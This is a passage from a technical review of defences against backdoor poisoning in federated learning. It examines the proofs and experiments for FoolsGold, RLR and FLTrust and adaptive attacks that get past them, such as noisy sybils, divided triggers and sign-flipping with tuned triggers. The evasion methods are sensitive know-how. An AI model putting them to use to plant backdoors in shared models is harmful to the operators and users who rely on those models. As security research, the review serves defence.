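Here |D₀| is the number of root examples, d is the number of parameters and σ₁ is a constant for the noise in the gradient. With 100 root examples and a million parameters, Δ₁ is about 189σ₁. Reducing it to σ₁ would take about 3.6 million root examples, far too many for a dataset meant to be small and labelled by hand.

A more basic problem is that ρ is never positive. The proof sets η = μ/(2L²), which makes the last term in ρ equal to μ/L. If μ is half of L, the bracket is at least 0.97 + 0.50 = 1.47, so the bound grows by at least 47% per round even if the root dataset is perfect. Because μ cannot exceed L, the bracket is always greater than 1, and no other learning rate changes this. The problem arises because one step in the proof allows the combined update to differ from the true gradient by twice the gradient's length, which is enough for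 the update to point in the opposite direction.

A better proof could not rescue the claim for any number of malicious clients at a fixed learning rate. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance to w*, the server's update is exact, and every client is malicious. All the clients send the same update, which has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to the server's. Since FLTrust divides by the total score, this update gets all the weight and the same length as the server's. With η = 0.5, the value used in the proof, the squared distance to w* changes in each round by a factor of

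1 − 2 · 0.5 · 0.1 + 0.5² = 1.15

The model's distance from w* therefore grows by about 7% every round, and after 100 rounds it is about a thousand times what it was at the start. A valid theorem would probably have to limit the malicious clients' share of the weight.

### A limit for every rule when honest clients differ

Some of these weaknesses come from the proofs, but non-IID data impose a limit that no proof can avoid. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shows that, for any training algorithm that relies on the clients' messages, there are cases in which the final squared gradient is at least of the order of (f/n) · ζ². Here ζ² is the average squared difference between an honest client's gradient and the honest average.

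Even if the server knows that at least nine of its ten clients are honest, it cannot always find the best shared model. Suppose the model has one parameter, and each client's loss is half the squared distance between that parameter and the client's own best value. Nine clients have a best value of 0, and the tenth sends updates that fit a best value of 10. The best shared value is the average, 1, if the tenth client is honest, and 0 if it is malicious. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so whatever value it chooses is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. More rounds or larger batches do not reduce this minimum error.

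The same ambiguity applies to backdoors. In the traffic-sign example, a malicious client teaches the model that a yellow square means "speed limit". An honest client from a country that marks speed limits this way could send identical updates. Krum, FoolsGold and RLR would have to treat both clients alike. FLTrust could treat them differently, but only if the root dataset contained such signs.

The limit is less severe when honest clients' gradients agree more closely. If one model can fit every client's data perfectly, all the honest gradients are zero at that model and the ambiguity matters less. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, which averages small random groups of updates before applying a rule such as Krum. This makes the rule's inputs more alike, but one malicious client contaminates its whole group's average. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and each group has two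 clients, up to ten of the 50 averages are contaminated, so the contaminated share of the rule's inputs can rise from 10% to 20%.

### Certificates for individual predictions

None of the theorems for FoolsGold, RLR and FLTrust bounds the attack success rate. The theorems concern the loss or the parameters, whereas such a bound has to concern the model's answers. Certified defences provide guarantees about those answers.

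In *CRFL* (2021), by Xie and colleagues, the server clips the global model's parameters to a maximum length and adds Gaussian noise in every round. After training, it makes many noisy copies of the model and takes a majority vote of their predictions for each input. If the winning class is far enough ahead, the result is provably the same as it would have been without the attack. The proof covers every attack below a certain size, where size depends on the number of malicious clients, the share of their data that they poison, how much they alter each example and how far they scale their updates. A larger trigger or a stronger scaling attack may therefore fall outside the guarantee. Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger attacks but makes the model less accurate.

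Voting can also give a certificate without adding noise. Suppose a server divides 100 clients into 20 fixed groups of five and trains a separate model with each group. A malicious client can corrupt only one model. If 16 models classify a sign as a stop sign and four as a speed limit, five malicious clients cannot have changed the outcome, because without them the vote would still have been at least 11 to 9 for the stop sign. The operator can check this margin for every input without knowing the trigger. But each model learns from only five clients, so with non-IID data the models may be too weak, or disagree too much, to produce a clear majority.

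## What the designers' own experiments found

FoolsGold, RLR and FLTrust have no guarantee against backdoors, so the evidence for them comes mainly from experiments. In most of its designers' tests, each defence reduced the attack success rate to a few percent or less. But the designers used different data, attacks and numbers of malicious clients, so a lower rate in one paper doesn't mean that its defence is better.

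| | FoolsGold | RLR | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Digits, faces, network traffic, product reviews | Clothing, handwriting, CIFAR-10 | Digits, clothing, CIFAR-10, tissue images, phone sensors |
| Split between clients | Mostly one class per client | IID, or one writer per client | IID, half of the data from one class, or one phone user per client |
| Models | Mostly single-layer | Convolutional networks | Convolutional networks, one linear model |
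| Clients | 10 to 50 honest clients plus sybils | 40 in the test with the largest malicious share | 30 to 100, and up to 400 on digits |
| Malicious share | From one client to 99% | Up to 40% | 20%, and up to 95% on digits |
| Main targeted attack | Relabelled examples without a trigger | Relabelled images with a trigger | Relabelled examples with a trigger, updates scaled up |
| Compared with | FedAvg, Multi-Krum | FedAvg, majority vote, FoolsGold | FedAvg, Krum, trimmed mean, median |

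Of the three design teams, only Ozdayi and colleagues tested one of the other two defences. Cao and colleagues did not compare FLTrust with FoolsGold or RLR, so their experiments cannot show whether using a trusted dataset works better than comparing the directions or signs of clients' updates.

### FoolsGold against many sybils

Fung and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST digits, photographs of ten people's faces, network-traffic records in 23 classes, and 1,500 Amazon product reviews in 50 classes. Each class had one honest client, which held all the data for that class. This extreme split suits FoolsGold because honest clients have no data in common.

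The models were mostly very small. The digit classifier had one layer with 7,840 parameters, one for each combination of pixel and digit. The face experiments used two pre-trained image networks, with 727,000 and 128 million parameters.

In most tests of FoolsGold, the sybils relabelled one class as another without adding a trigger. The attack success rate was therefore the share of ordinary test examples from the first class that the model assigned to the second. In the largest test, 990 sybils labelled 1s as 7s while ten honest clients trained normally. FoolsGold stopped the attack and kept accuracy high. It also worked in most tests with five sybils and in tests where several groups attacked different classes at once.

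Fung and colleagues repeated the five-sybil attack for all 90 ways of relabelling one digit as another, to check that the result did not depend on the choice of digits. The highest attack success rate was 2%. On the product reviews, five sybils reached 4.76% when every client trained on one example at a time, which was the test with the greatest random differences between updates.

FoolsGold performed worst against a lone attacker, as its design would suggest. On the network-traffic data, it also wrongly classed an honest client as the attacker's partner and reduced that client's weight, which made the model worse at recognising the client's class.

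### When clients share data

Fung and colleagues also varied how much the clients' data overlapped, from a single class per client to an even sample of all classes. They used five levels of overlap for the honest clients and five for the sybils, and tested all 25 combinations on digits and faces. Each test had ten honest clients and five sybils, and the sybils labelled examples of one class as another. The attack success rate stayed below 1% in every test.

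This is the best evidence that FoolsGold can work with IID data. In the IID test, the sybils had the same mix of images as the honest clients but mislabelled one class. A plausible explanation is that correctly labelled images produce only small changes to the model once it has learned them, while mislabelled images keep producing large changes in the same direction. The sybils' updates would then still resemble each other more than the honest clients' updates do.

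However, all 25 combinations involved five sybils. They say nothing about how FoolsGold treats a lone attacker among similar honest clients.

### Comparison with Multi-Krum

Fung and colleagues compared FoolsGold with FedAvg and Multi-Krum on digit classification, using ten honest clients and up to nine sybils. They configured Multi-Krum with the exact number of sybils.

FedAvg again failed with two sybils. Multi-Krum worked as long as sybils made up no more than a third of all clients, which meant at most five sybils alongside ten honest clients. FoolsGold still worked with nine sybils. Multi-Krum did particularly badly with non-IID data because it removed honest clients, as in the ten-client example.

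Fung and colleagues then ran a similar comparison with a real trigger. The sybils added a white pixel to the bottom right corner of random digit images and labelled them all as 7s. FoolsGold again stopped large groups of sybils. The result was the same whether clients sent an update after every training step or after several.

With only one malicious client, the attack success rate was 0%, but that figure does not reflect the loss of accuracy, which fell below 80% because the model rarely recognised 7s. FoolsGold had probably matched the attacker, which labelled everything as 7, with the honest client that held the real 7s, and reduced the weight of both.

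The FoolsGold evaluation included only one backdoor trigger, a white pixel on MNIST, so the evidence that the defence works is much stronger for relabelling attacks by groups of sybils than for backdoors in general.

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold and Multi-Krum (with f = 1), separately and together, against five sybils and a lone client attacking at the same time. The lone client sent updates pointing straight at its own goal. FoolsGold alone failed to stop the lone client, and Multi-Krum alone failed to stop the sybils, but the two combined stopped both attacks.

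### Removing parts of FoolsGold

In most tests, Fung and colleagues left out both the history and the weighting of indicative parameters. The test with 990 sybils therefore used a simpler method that compared whole updates from the current round. This shows that neither part is necessary when sybils do not try to look different from one another.

They tested the history, pardoning and the logit function separately, each in a situation where it ought to matter:

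- **History.** Five sybils trained on one digit image at a time, and only 80% of their data was poisoned, so their updates varied greatly from round to round. FoolsGold stopped the attack with the history but not without it.
- **Pardoning.** Five groups of sybils labelled different kinds of malicious network traffic as normal. FoolsGold stopped them with or without pardoning. Without it, however, the model made more mistakes on normal traffic, which suggests that FoolsGold was penalising the honest client with that data.
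- **Logit function.** Without it, the 990 sybils succeeded.

They tested the weighting of parameters only against sybils that deliberately added noise, a case that belongs with the adaptive attacks.

### RLR against triggers

Ozdayi and colleagues mainly tested attacks that use triggers. In their IID test, each client had a random share of Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 small training images of clothing in ten classes. The malicious clients added a trigger to some images of one class and relabelled them as another.

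With FedAvg, the attack success rate was 100% and main-task accuracy was 93.4%. RLR reduced the attack success rate to 0% and lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point, to 92.9%. FoolsGold left the attack success rate at 100%.

The non-IID tests used FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset with one writer per client. With a copyright sign or an Apple logo as the trigger, RLR reduced the attack success rate from about 99.5% to 0%. Accuracy fell from 98.5% to about 95%, so the model made roughly three times as many mistakes. Non-IID data should cause a larger drop in accuracy, since honest clients disagree on more signs.

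On CIFAR-10, RLR lowered the attack success rate from 88.6% to 9.0%. Some of the remaining 9% may be ordinary error, because even a model without a backdoor misclassifies some images as the target class.

### RLR with more malicious clients

RLR reduces accuracy more as the number of malicious clients grows, because the server has to raise the threshold. With 40% of the clients malicious, accuracy fell to 82.5%.

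The voting rule makes such a loss likely. Suppose 16 of 40 clients are malicious and the threshold is 20, as in the experiment mentioned earlier. If the malicious clients' votes on a parameter cancel out, the 24 honest clients must reach a net vote of 20, which requires a split of at least 22 to 2. Otherwise, the server reverses the step. The requirement is less strict on parameters where malicious clients vote with the honest majority.

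RLR could not have passed FoolsGold's largest test, which had 990 sybils and ten honest clients. RLR's threshold would have to be at least 991 to stop the sybils from reaching it alone, but the honest clients' net vote cannot exceed 10.

### Switching RLR on late

A server can limit the loss of accuracy by training with FedAvg first and switching to RLR near the end, so that it reverses steps in only a few rounds. This did not always remove the backdoor, and in one late-activation test by Ozdayi and colleagues with a threshold of 7, the attack success rate was still 45%. An operator relying on a late switch therefore needs to know that the threshold is high enough, which is hard to check without the trigger.

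### Runs in which RLR failed

The type of trigger also mattered. In one run with the copyright logo, the attack success rate under RLR was 98.7%, so the defence had almost no effect. Another run in the trigger tests ended at 28.4%. RLR reduced the success rate with the same logo to 0% in the non-IID tests described above, so the logo alone cannot explain the failure.

One possible reason is that a logo covers more of the image than a single corner pixel. Some of the pixels under it also vary in ordinary images, so honest clients vote on the parameters attached to them. If enough of those votes happen to agree with the attacker's, the server applies the update. Whatever the cause, a defence that stops most triggers gives little protection, because the attacker chooses the trigger and can try several until one works.

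### Why FoolsGold succeeded in one paper and failed in the other

Fung and colleagues found that FoolsGold withstood 990 sybils, but when Ozdayi and colleagues tested it on Fashion-MNIST, it had no effect on the attack success rate. The results are compatible because the two tests used different numbers of sybils and split the data differently.

In the first test, each honest client had a different digit, while the sybils all had mislabelled 1s, so the sybils were by far the most similar clients. In the second, the honest clients resembled each other because they had random samples of the same data, and the malicious clients were a minority. FoolsGold has less similarity to detect when there are fewer malicious clients, and a lone attacker among similar honest clients can escape it entirely.

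The data split alone does not explain the failure, since FoolsGold also stopped five sybils with IID data. The number of sybils probably matters more. The attacks also differed. In Fung and colleagues' IID test, the sybils mislabelled every image they had of one class, whereas Ozdayi and colleagues' malicious clients altered only some of theirs. The malicious clients' updates therefore reflected more ordinary training, which may have made them harder to tell from honest clients.

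The Fashion-MNIST result is therefore fair evidence that RLR covers a case FoolsGold doesn't, but not that RLR is the better defence against large groups of sybils.

### FLTrust against the scaling attack

Cao and colleagues used five datasets and split one of them, MNIST, in two ways, giving six test settings. Most settings had 100 clients. CH-MNIST, a set of tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer, had 40. The phone dataset had 30, each representing one person whose phone sensors recorded activities such as walking and sitting. A fifth of the clients were malicious. Every client took part in every round and trained for one step before sending its update. The server had 100 root examples drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data.

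The malicious clients copied their own examples, added a trigger to the copies and gave them the attacker's label. They trained on the originals and the copies together, then multiplied their updates by the total number of clients. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Data | FedAvg | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, non-IID | 100% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
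| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 3% | 85% | 5% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 7% | 96% | 96% | 2% |
| Phone sensors | 81% | 3% | 36% | 13% | 1% |
| CH-MNIST | 20% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 3% |

The attack's success rate against FLTrust was 0% on IID MNIST and at most 3% in all six settings. The tissue images are a weak test because the attack mostly failed even against FedAvg.

Krum also did well by this measure, as expected, since an update 100 times too long is far from all the others. FLTrust's main advantage over Krum was accuracy. Without an attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84% with FedAvg, 82% with FLTrust and 46% with Krum. Under the untargeted attacks, FLTrust's accuracy stayed within four percentage points of FedAvg's attack-free level.

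### An exaggerated attack

The scaling factor was much larger than needed to make up for averaging. With 100 equally weighted clients, 20 malicious clients need a factor of only five. They used 100, so together they moved the model by 20 times the update that each had computed.

On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the FedAvg model's accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing between ten classes, while the attack success rate was 100%. The model was probably giving every image the attacker's label. An operator would notice such low accuracy immediately, so this is not a backdoor in the usual sense. However, the attack created a working backdoor on non-IID MNIST, where accuracy under FedAvg was 98%, and on the phone data, where it was 96%.

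FLTrust rescales every update, so the malicious clients gained nothing by scaling theirs. Its low attack success rates are therefore also evidence that it can resist a repeated, unscaled attack by a fifth of the clients. But comparing those rates with FedAvg's 100% exaggerates how much the trust scores contribute, because the scaling still affected FedAvg.

### Removing parts of FLTrust

Cao and colleagues tested several versions of FLTrust on non-IID MNIST.

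| Version | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under scaling attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FLTrust | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Only long updates shortened | 94% | 94% | 1% |
| No rescaling | 95% | 6% | 8% |
| Negative scores allowed | 72% | 6% | 8% |
| Server's update included | 93% | 92% | 1% |

Without rescaling, the trust scores did not stop the attack from destroying the model. When the server shortened long updates but left short ones alone, accuracy was almost as high as with full FLTrust. Lengthening short updates therefore seems to contribute little, at least on this dataset.

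Rescaling alone probably neutralises much of the attack. Cao and colleagues did not test a version that rescaled the updates and then gave all clients equal weight, so it is unclear how much the trust scores add. The scores may add a good deal, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker with 20% of the clients can succeed without scaling.

Allowing negative scores reduced accuracy from 95% to 72% even without an attack. Many honest updates must therefore have pointed away from the server's update at some stage of training, and the cut-off at zero discards them.

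The clients' updates still improve accuracy. A model that the server trained only on its 100 root examples reached 79%, compared with 95% for FLTrust.

### More clients, more attackers and larger root datasets

On non-IID MNIST, FLTrust kept the attack success rate near zero with 50 to 400 clients, a fifth of them malicious. Increasing the root dataset from 100 to 500 examples improved the results only slightly.

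With FLTrust, the attack's success rate on MNIST stayed near zero even when 95% of the clients were malicious. This is surprising, because the malicious clients must have held most of the weight unless their trust scores were far below those of the few honest clients. In the *Federated Art Chase* experiment where every client was malicious, the backdoor worked on about half of the attacker's inputs. The few honest clients in the MNIST test may explain some of the difference, but so may the data, the model and the share of poisoned examples. The MNIST result therefore does not establish that FLTrust would withstand a 95% malicious majority elsewhere. MNIST was also one of the easier settings, since Krum, trimmed mean and the median stopped the same attack there when a smaller share of the clients was malicious.

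### An unbalanced root dataset

Cao and colleagues drew a growing share of the root dataset from a single class to test how representative it has to be. The table gives accuracy under the scaling attack, followed by the attack success rate. In the first column, the root dataset has the same mix of classes as the clients' data, so the single class makes up 10% of it for the image sets shown and 17% for the phone data.

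| Data | Same mix as clients | 40% from one class | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, non-IID | 95% / 0% | 94% / 0% | 93% / 1% | 88% / 0% | 14% / 1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89% / 2% | 88% / 4% | 87% / 2% | 85% / 3% | 10% / 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% / 2% | 82% / 3% | 78% / 4% | 10% / 0% | 10% / 0% |
| Phone sensors | 95% / 1% | 94% / 2% | 94% / 3% | 93% / 5% | 52% / 34% |

When 40% of FLTrust's root examples came from one class, accuracy was at most one percentage point lower than with a balanced set. On CIFAR-10, training collapsed when the share reached 80%, even without an attack. The low attack success rates in the collapsed runs are not evidence of protection, because a model that gives every image the same wrong label doesn't respond to the trigger.

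Untargeted attacks caused problems sooner. When 60% of the root examples for Fashion-MNIST came from one class, one such attack reduced accuracy from 85% to 10%. An operator who tests FLTrust only without attacks could therefore miss that the root dataset is too unbalanced.

These tests varied only the class proportions. They did not include a root dataset with the right proportions but the wrong kind of examples, such as digits written by people from one country. They also did not include the most uneven client data. In the non-IID image tests, about half of each client's examples came from one class and the rest were spread over the others. On MNIST, each digit was the main class for about ten clients.

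Fung and colleagues had already found that a server using trusted data can misjudge honest clients when each client has only one class. They tested a different defence, which rejects an update if it makes the model less accurate on a validation set. The set contained 10,000 digit images, spread evenly across all ten digits, and five sybils labelled 1s as 7s. Nine of the ten honest clients received negative scores in every round, as did the sybils, because an update that improves the model on one digit tends to make it worse on the other nine. FLTrust compares the directions of updates instead of measuring accuracy, so it would not necessarily fail in the same way, but Cao and colleagues did not test it with one class per client.

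## Tests with attackers who adapt to the defence

In most of the designers' experiments, the attacker behaved the same way whichever defence the server used. A real attacker can read the published rules and design an adaptive attack to break an assumption the defence depends on. FoolsGold assumes that malicious clients' updates resemble each other, RLR assumes that a backdoor needs changes that honest clients don't support, and FLTrust assumes that a harmful update points away from the server's own.

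### FoolsGold: sybils that hide their resemblance

Fung and colleagues tested two sybils that added opposite noise to their updates, so that the updates looked different but the noise cancelled when the server summed the updates. They ran the test on their small digit classifier and varied the share of parameters that the server treated as indicative and used to compare clients.

The attack succeeded when the server compared all the parameters. When it compared fewer than 10% of them, the attack success rate fell to almost 0%. At 1%, accuracy began to fall because honest clients looked alike too. Weighting each parameter by its size worked about as well as the best cut-off, so the operator does not have to choose one.

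Digit images suit this countermeasure because their large black areas give the sybils many unimportant parameters to add noise to. The test is therefore weak evidence that FoolsGold can handle noise in parameters that matter.

In the second test, the sybils tracked how similar their updates were to one another. They sent poisoned updates only when the similarity was below a chosen limit, and noise otherwise. A lower limit makes detection less likely but leaves fewer rounds for the attack. If sybils attack in only a quarter of the rounds, for example, four times as many are needed to have the same influence.

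FoolsGold stopped the attack when the sybils' similarity limit was above 0.27. With a limit of 0.01, it did not detect them, but the attacker needed at least ten sybils for each honest client whose data opposed the attack, compared with slightly more than one under plain averaging. Fung and colleagues calculated these numbers from a run with two sybils. The true number could be higher, because each sybil in a larger group must differ from more partners.

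They reply that the attacker cannot know how many sybils it needs without knowing the number of honest clients and their data. This is a weak obstacle because extra sybils do not make the attack fail. Their largest test had 99 sybils for each of the ten honest clients. FoolsGold stopped these sybils when they made no effort to look different from one another, but an informed attacker might have needed only about a hundred, even if all ten honest clients had opposed the attack.

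Fung and colleagues suggest making FoolsGold less predictable, for example by comparing a random subset of parameters. Sybils could then no longer calculate exactly how similar their updates would appear to the server.

### RLR: inverted training and a divided trigger

Ozdayi and colleagues tested an attacker who negates the malicious clients' loss function, so that they train to weaken the backdoor, and hopes that the server will reverse the result. The attack failed, with a success rate of 0.7% on IID data and 3% on non-IID data.

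However, it did reduce accuracy, which was 90.8% with IID data, compared with 93.3% under the ordinary attack with the same clipping limit. Negating the loss also made the malicious updates so long that training diverged unless the server clipped them. The result therefore applies to RLR with norm clipping, and only to clients that invert their whole training objective.

Ozdayi and colleagues also tested RLR against the distributed backdoor attack, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each malicious client trains on one fragment of the trigger, and the attacker later uses the complete trigger. This makes the malicious updates less conspicuous and less like each other. Four of 40 clients each added one line of a plus sign to photographs of dogs and labelled them as horses. The data were IID, and the learning threshold was 8. Ozdayi and colleagues report that RLR performed well against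 this attack.

Dividing the trigger probably makes the attack easier for RLR to stop. If a parameter responds to only one fragment, only one malicious client has a reason to vote on it, whereas all four would vote the same way if they used the complete trigger. The test is therefore less demanding for RLR than it would be for FoolsGold.

### FLTrust: an attack on accuracy

Cao and colleagues gave their attacker much more knowledge: every honest client's update, the server's update and all the trust scores. They adapted a general attack framework by Minghong Fang and colleagues, which searches for the malicious updates that push the global model as far as possible against the direction it would otherwise have taken. A fifth of the clients were malicious.

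The table gives the error rate, which is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model misclassified. The adaptive attack starts from the trimmed-mean attack, an older untargeted attack.

| Data | FedAvg, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, trimmed-mean attack | FLTrust, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| MNIST, non-IID | 4% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 11% | 14% | 14% |
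| CIFAR-10 | 16% | 18% | 20% | 20% |
| Phone sensors | 3% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| CH-MNIST | 10% | 10% | 13% | 13% |

Under the adaptive attack, FLTrust's error was at most four percentage points higher than FedAvg's error without an attack. On IID MNIST, FLTrust's error was still 4% when 60% of the clients were malicious.

The adaptive attack on FLTrust did no more damage than the attack it started from. FLTrust may have left the attacker no way to do more damage, or the search may have been too limited to find one. The search adjusted each malicious update only 100 times, each time along one random direction, although the digit model had more than 100,000 parameters. Cao and colleagues chose these settings so that the search would converge.

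One result suggests that the search could find damaging updates. When the server included its own update in the average, the adaptive attack raised the error on non-IID MNIST to 94%, compared with 10% for the trimmed-mean attack. This is surprising, because the server's update is clean and has the highest possible trust score, so including it should make the average safer.

The greater limitation is the attacker's goal. FLTrust firmly limits both the length and the direction of the step for an attacker who wants to reverse training, but it is much less restrictive when a backdoor attacker pushes the model at right angles to the server's update.

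Cao and colleagues did not test FLTrust against a backdoor attacker who knows its aggregation rule. Their only backdoor test used the plain scaling attack. Their results with adaptive attacks are good evidence that FLTrust protects accuracy, but they don't show that it stops an adaptive backdoor attack.

### A divided trigger when clients' data differ

An attacker may not need to know the defence if the honest clients' data are uneven enough. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) tested nine defences, including FoolsGold, FLTrust and FLAME but not RLR, against the distributed backdoor attack. They did not adapt the attack to each defence.

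Ye and colleagues used 100 clients, 30% of them malicious, and the server selected 25 in each round. The malicious clients poisoned 20% of their data. The researchers varied how the clients' data differed, for example by giving each client only two or three classes, adding different amounts of noise to the images or giving clients different numbers of examples. They counted a defence as successful if it brought the attack success rate below 20% and lowered accuracy by no more than three percentage points.

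With non-IID data, the attack success rate against FLTrust stayed above 92%. FLTrust typically identified only 45% to 55% of the malicious clients. An average round had seven or eight malicious clients, so about four would have gone undetected.

This is much higher than the rates of at most 3% that Cao and colleagues found against the scaling attack, but the two studies differed in several ways. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, a fifth of the clients were malicious, every client took part in every round, and each trained for one step. In the later study, clients trained for three passes through their data, so each update can fit the peculiarities of one client's examples more closely. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to differences between the server's clean data and honest clients' data.

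They also say FLTrust relies on a distance threshold that is hard to set. The only threshold in the published rule is a fixed cut-off at a cosine similarity of zero. If the tested version used a different threshold to accept or reject clients, its results may not apply fully to the original.

FoolsGold worked when clients differed in image noise or in the number of examples, but failed when they had different mixes of classes, with an attack success rate above 92%. In earlier tests by Fung and colleagues, it stopped groups of sybils even when each honest client had a different class. The results differ because Fung and colleagues' sybils all held the same mislabelled class, while the malicious clients in the later study had different mixes of classes, as real users' phones would if an attacker took them over. These different mixes made the malicious clients' updates to the output layer, which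 FoolsGold compares, less similar.

FoolsGold works better against fake clients that share an attacker's data than against compromised clients that keep their own. An attacker could make fake clients resemble compromised ones by giving them different data.

With two classes per client on CIFAR-10, FoolsGold failed when malicious clients poisoned 20% of their data but succeeded at 40% and 50%. More poisoned examples make malicious updates more alike, so an attacker can avoid detection by training mostly on clean data. This result supports the earlier explanation of why FoolsGold failed on Fashion-MNIST, where malicious clients altered only some of their images. FLTrust failed to stop the backdoor at every share of poisoned data from 10% to 50%.

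FLAME, the clustering filter, succeeded in most settings but failed with the most uneven class mixes, where the attack success rate was 91.87%. With two classes per client, it also failed when malicious clients trained for one pass through their data instead of three, because their updates then stayed closer to the global model.

Ye and colleagues argue that if a defence cannot stop the distributed attack, it will do even worse against more advanced ones. This is plausible for FLTrust but less certain for FoolsGold. Dividing the trigger reduces the similarity that FoolsGold uses to detect attackers, so a stronger attack in which all clients use the same trigger might be easier for it to catch.

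### Backdoors on rare inputs

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues built backdoors on rare inputs, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks. These backdoors break a different assumption, because robust aggregation usually relies on honest clients' data to counteract the attack. If hardly any honest client has such photographs, ordinary training does little to correct the false label. FLTrust's small root dataset is unlikely to include them either.

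Wang and colleagues showed that detecting a backdoor is NP-hard. They also proved that a model robust to backdoors must be robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly to make a model err. Ordinary neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, so they are also vulnerable to backdoors. The theorem shows that a model can contain a backdoor, but not that a particular server will accept the updates needed to plant a given one.

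Ye and colleagues tested this attack on CIFAR-10, with each honest client holding images from only one class. They chose this case because honest and malicious clients then behave similarly, each attaching one label to a kind of image that few other clients have. FoolsGold was the only one of the nine defences that stopped the attack. The malicious clients all drew their rare images from the same source, so their updates were very similar.

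FoolsGold may also have penalised honest clients for resembling each other, since CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and about seven of the 70 honest clients would have held each one. This could have lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary images, but the published results for this test don't include that accuracy. They give the attack success rate and the share of malicious clients detected.

Ye and colleagues expect that an adaptive attacker could easily get past FoolsGold here by adding random noise or by training its clients to differ, but did not test this. They also conclude that every defence must fail once the honest clients' data differ enough. Their own result shows that the effect depends on the attack, since FoolsGold failed against a divided trigger when each client had two classes, but succeeded against malicious clients with shared data when each client had one.

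### Changes that honest clients hardly oppose

Neurotoxin, an attack published in 2022, confines the backdoor to parameters that honest clients seldom change much, so honest training is less likely to erase it after the attacker leaves. This does not necessarily help against RLR. If honest clients' updates to a parameter have mixed signs, the net vote may fall below the threshold, and the server then reverses the step for that parameter.

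Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, compared their own attack with Neurotoxin and the distributed attack. (Pei Fang is not the Minghong Fang who worked on FLTrust.) They tested the attacks against seven defences, including RLR and Bulyan but not FoolsGold or FLTrust. Four of 20 clients were malicious, and the data were non-IID. Neurotoxin and the distributed attack both failed against RLR on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs. RLR can therefore stop a divided trigger even when the clients' data differ, at least at this level of unevenness.

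Their own attack easily got past RLR. In it, the malicious clients change the signs of a small share of the parameters, usually about 1%, choosing those that matter least to the main task. They also adjust the trigger during training so that the model responds to it more strongly. Ordinary training on clean and poisoned images then makes the rest of the update look more like an honest one.

This breaks RLR's assumption that a backdoor requires widespread disagreement with honest clients. Fang and Chen measured the share of parameters on which the server reversed the step. Their attack left this share close to its level without a special attack, while the distributed attack raised it considerably.

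In this measurement, the attack adds little disagreement overall. The result cannot show whether the server accepted the deliberate sign changes, because reversing every step on 1% of the parameters would raise total disagreement by at most one percentage point.

The adjusted trigger may explain more of the attack's success than the sign changes do. Fang and Chen tested its parts separately against CRFL, the certified defence that clips the global model and adds noise. The table gives the attack success rates after 100 rounds.

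| Parts of the attack | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training on poisoned images | 84.5% | 65.5% |
| Training and sign changes | 85.6% | 67.5% |
| Training, sign changes and an adjusted trigger | 98.8% | 99.9% |

The sign changes added one or two percentage points, while adjusting the trigger added 13 on CIFAR-10 and 32 on Tiny-ImageNet. The proportions could differ for RLR, which uses signs directly. But a trigger tuned to the model may work partly as an adversarial example, and no aggregation rule can remove that part of the effect. Most of the designers' own tests used a fixed trigger, so they did not measure this effect.

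The results for Bulyan show that a convergence guarantee can offer little protection against backdoors. With 20 clients, Bulyan should tolerate four malicious ones, but with four the attack succeeded 61.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 92.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. To get past Bulyan on both datasets, the attacker had to choose parameters that were small and rarely changed, and it needed more rounds than against the other defences.

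Adding more noise in CRFL stopped the attack in most rounds but cut the model's accuracy by nearly half. Fang and Chen still recommend Bulyan or CRFL for operators who can accept lower accuracy.

### What the attacker must know and control

Defenders can object that adaptive attacks assume knowledge or a number of clients that a real attacker would struggle to obtain. This is much truer of some tests than of others.

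| Attack | Defences tested, of the three | Malicious clients | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and timing (Fung and colleagues) | FoolsGold | At least ten per opposing honest client at the strictest limit | The rule and the sybils' own updates |
| Inverted training (Ozdayi and colleagues) | RLR | 10% | That the server uses RLR |
| Attack on accuracy (Cao and colleagues) | FLTrust | 20%, and up to 60% | All updates, including the server's |
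| Divided trigger, uneven data (Ye and colleagues) | FoolsGold, FLTrust | 30% | Nothing about the defence |
| Rare inputs, one class per client (Ye and colleagues) | FoolsGold, FLTrust | 30% | Nothing about the defence |
| Few parameters, adjusted trigger (Fang and Chen) | RLR | 20% | The global models that clients receive |

The objection that these attackers know unrealistically much is weak here. Only one attacker knew other clients' updates, and FLTrust resisted it, which makes the evidence that FLTrust protects accuracy more convincing. The successful attacks needed much less knowledge. Even FoolsGold's indicative parameters are not secret, since the server derives them from the global model that it sends to every selected client.

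A stronger objection concerns the number of malicious clients. When Fang and Chen reduced it from four of the 20 clients to two, their attack's success rate against Bulyan fell from 61.2% to 10.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.5% to 10.0% on Tiny-ImageNet. They did not report the same comparison for RLR. However, their server selected clients at random, and they criticise earlier tests of the distributed attack for guaranteeing a certain number of malicious clients in every round.

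An attacker can also make up for missing knowledge by trial and error. Whenever the server selects a client the attacker controls, that client receives the current global model and can check whether the backdoor works. The server can't run this test because it doesn't know the trigger.

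## Independent comparisons

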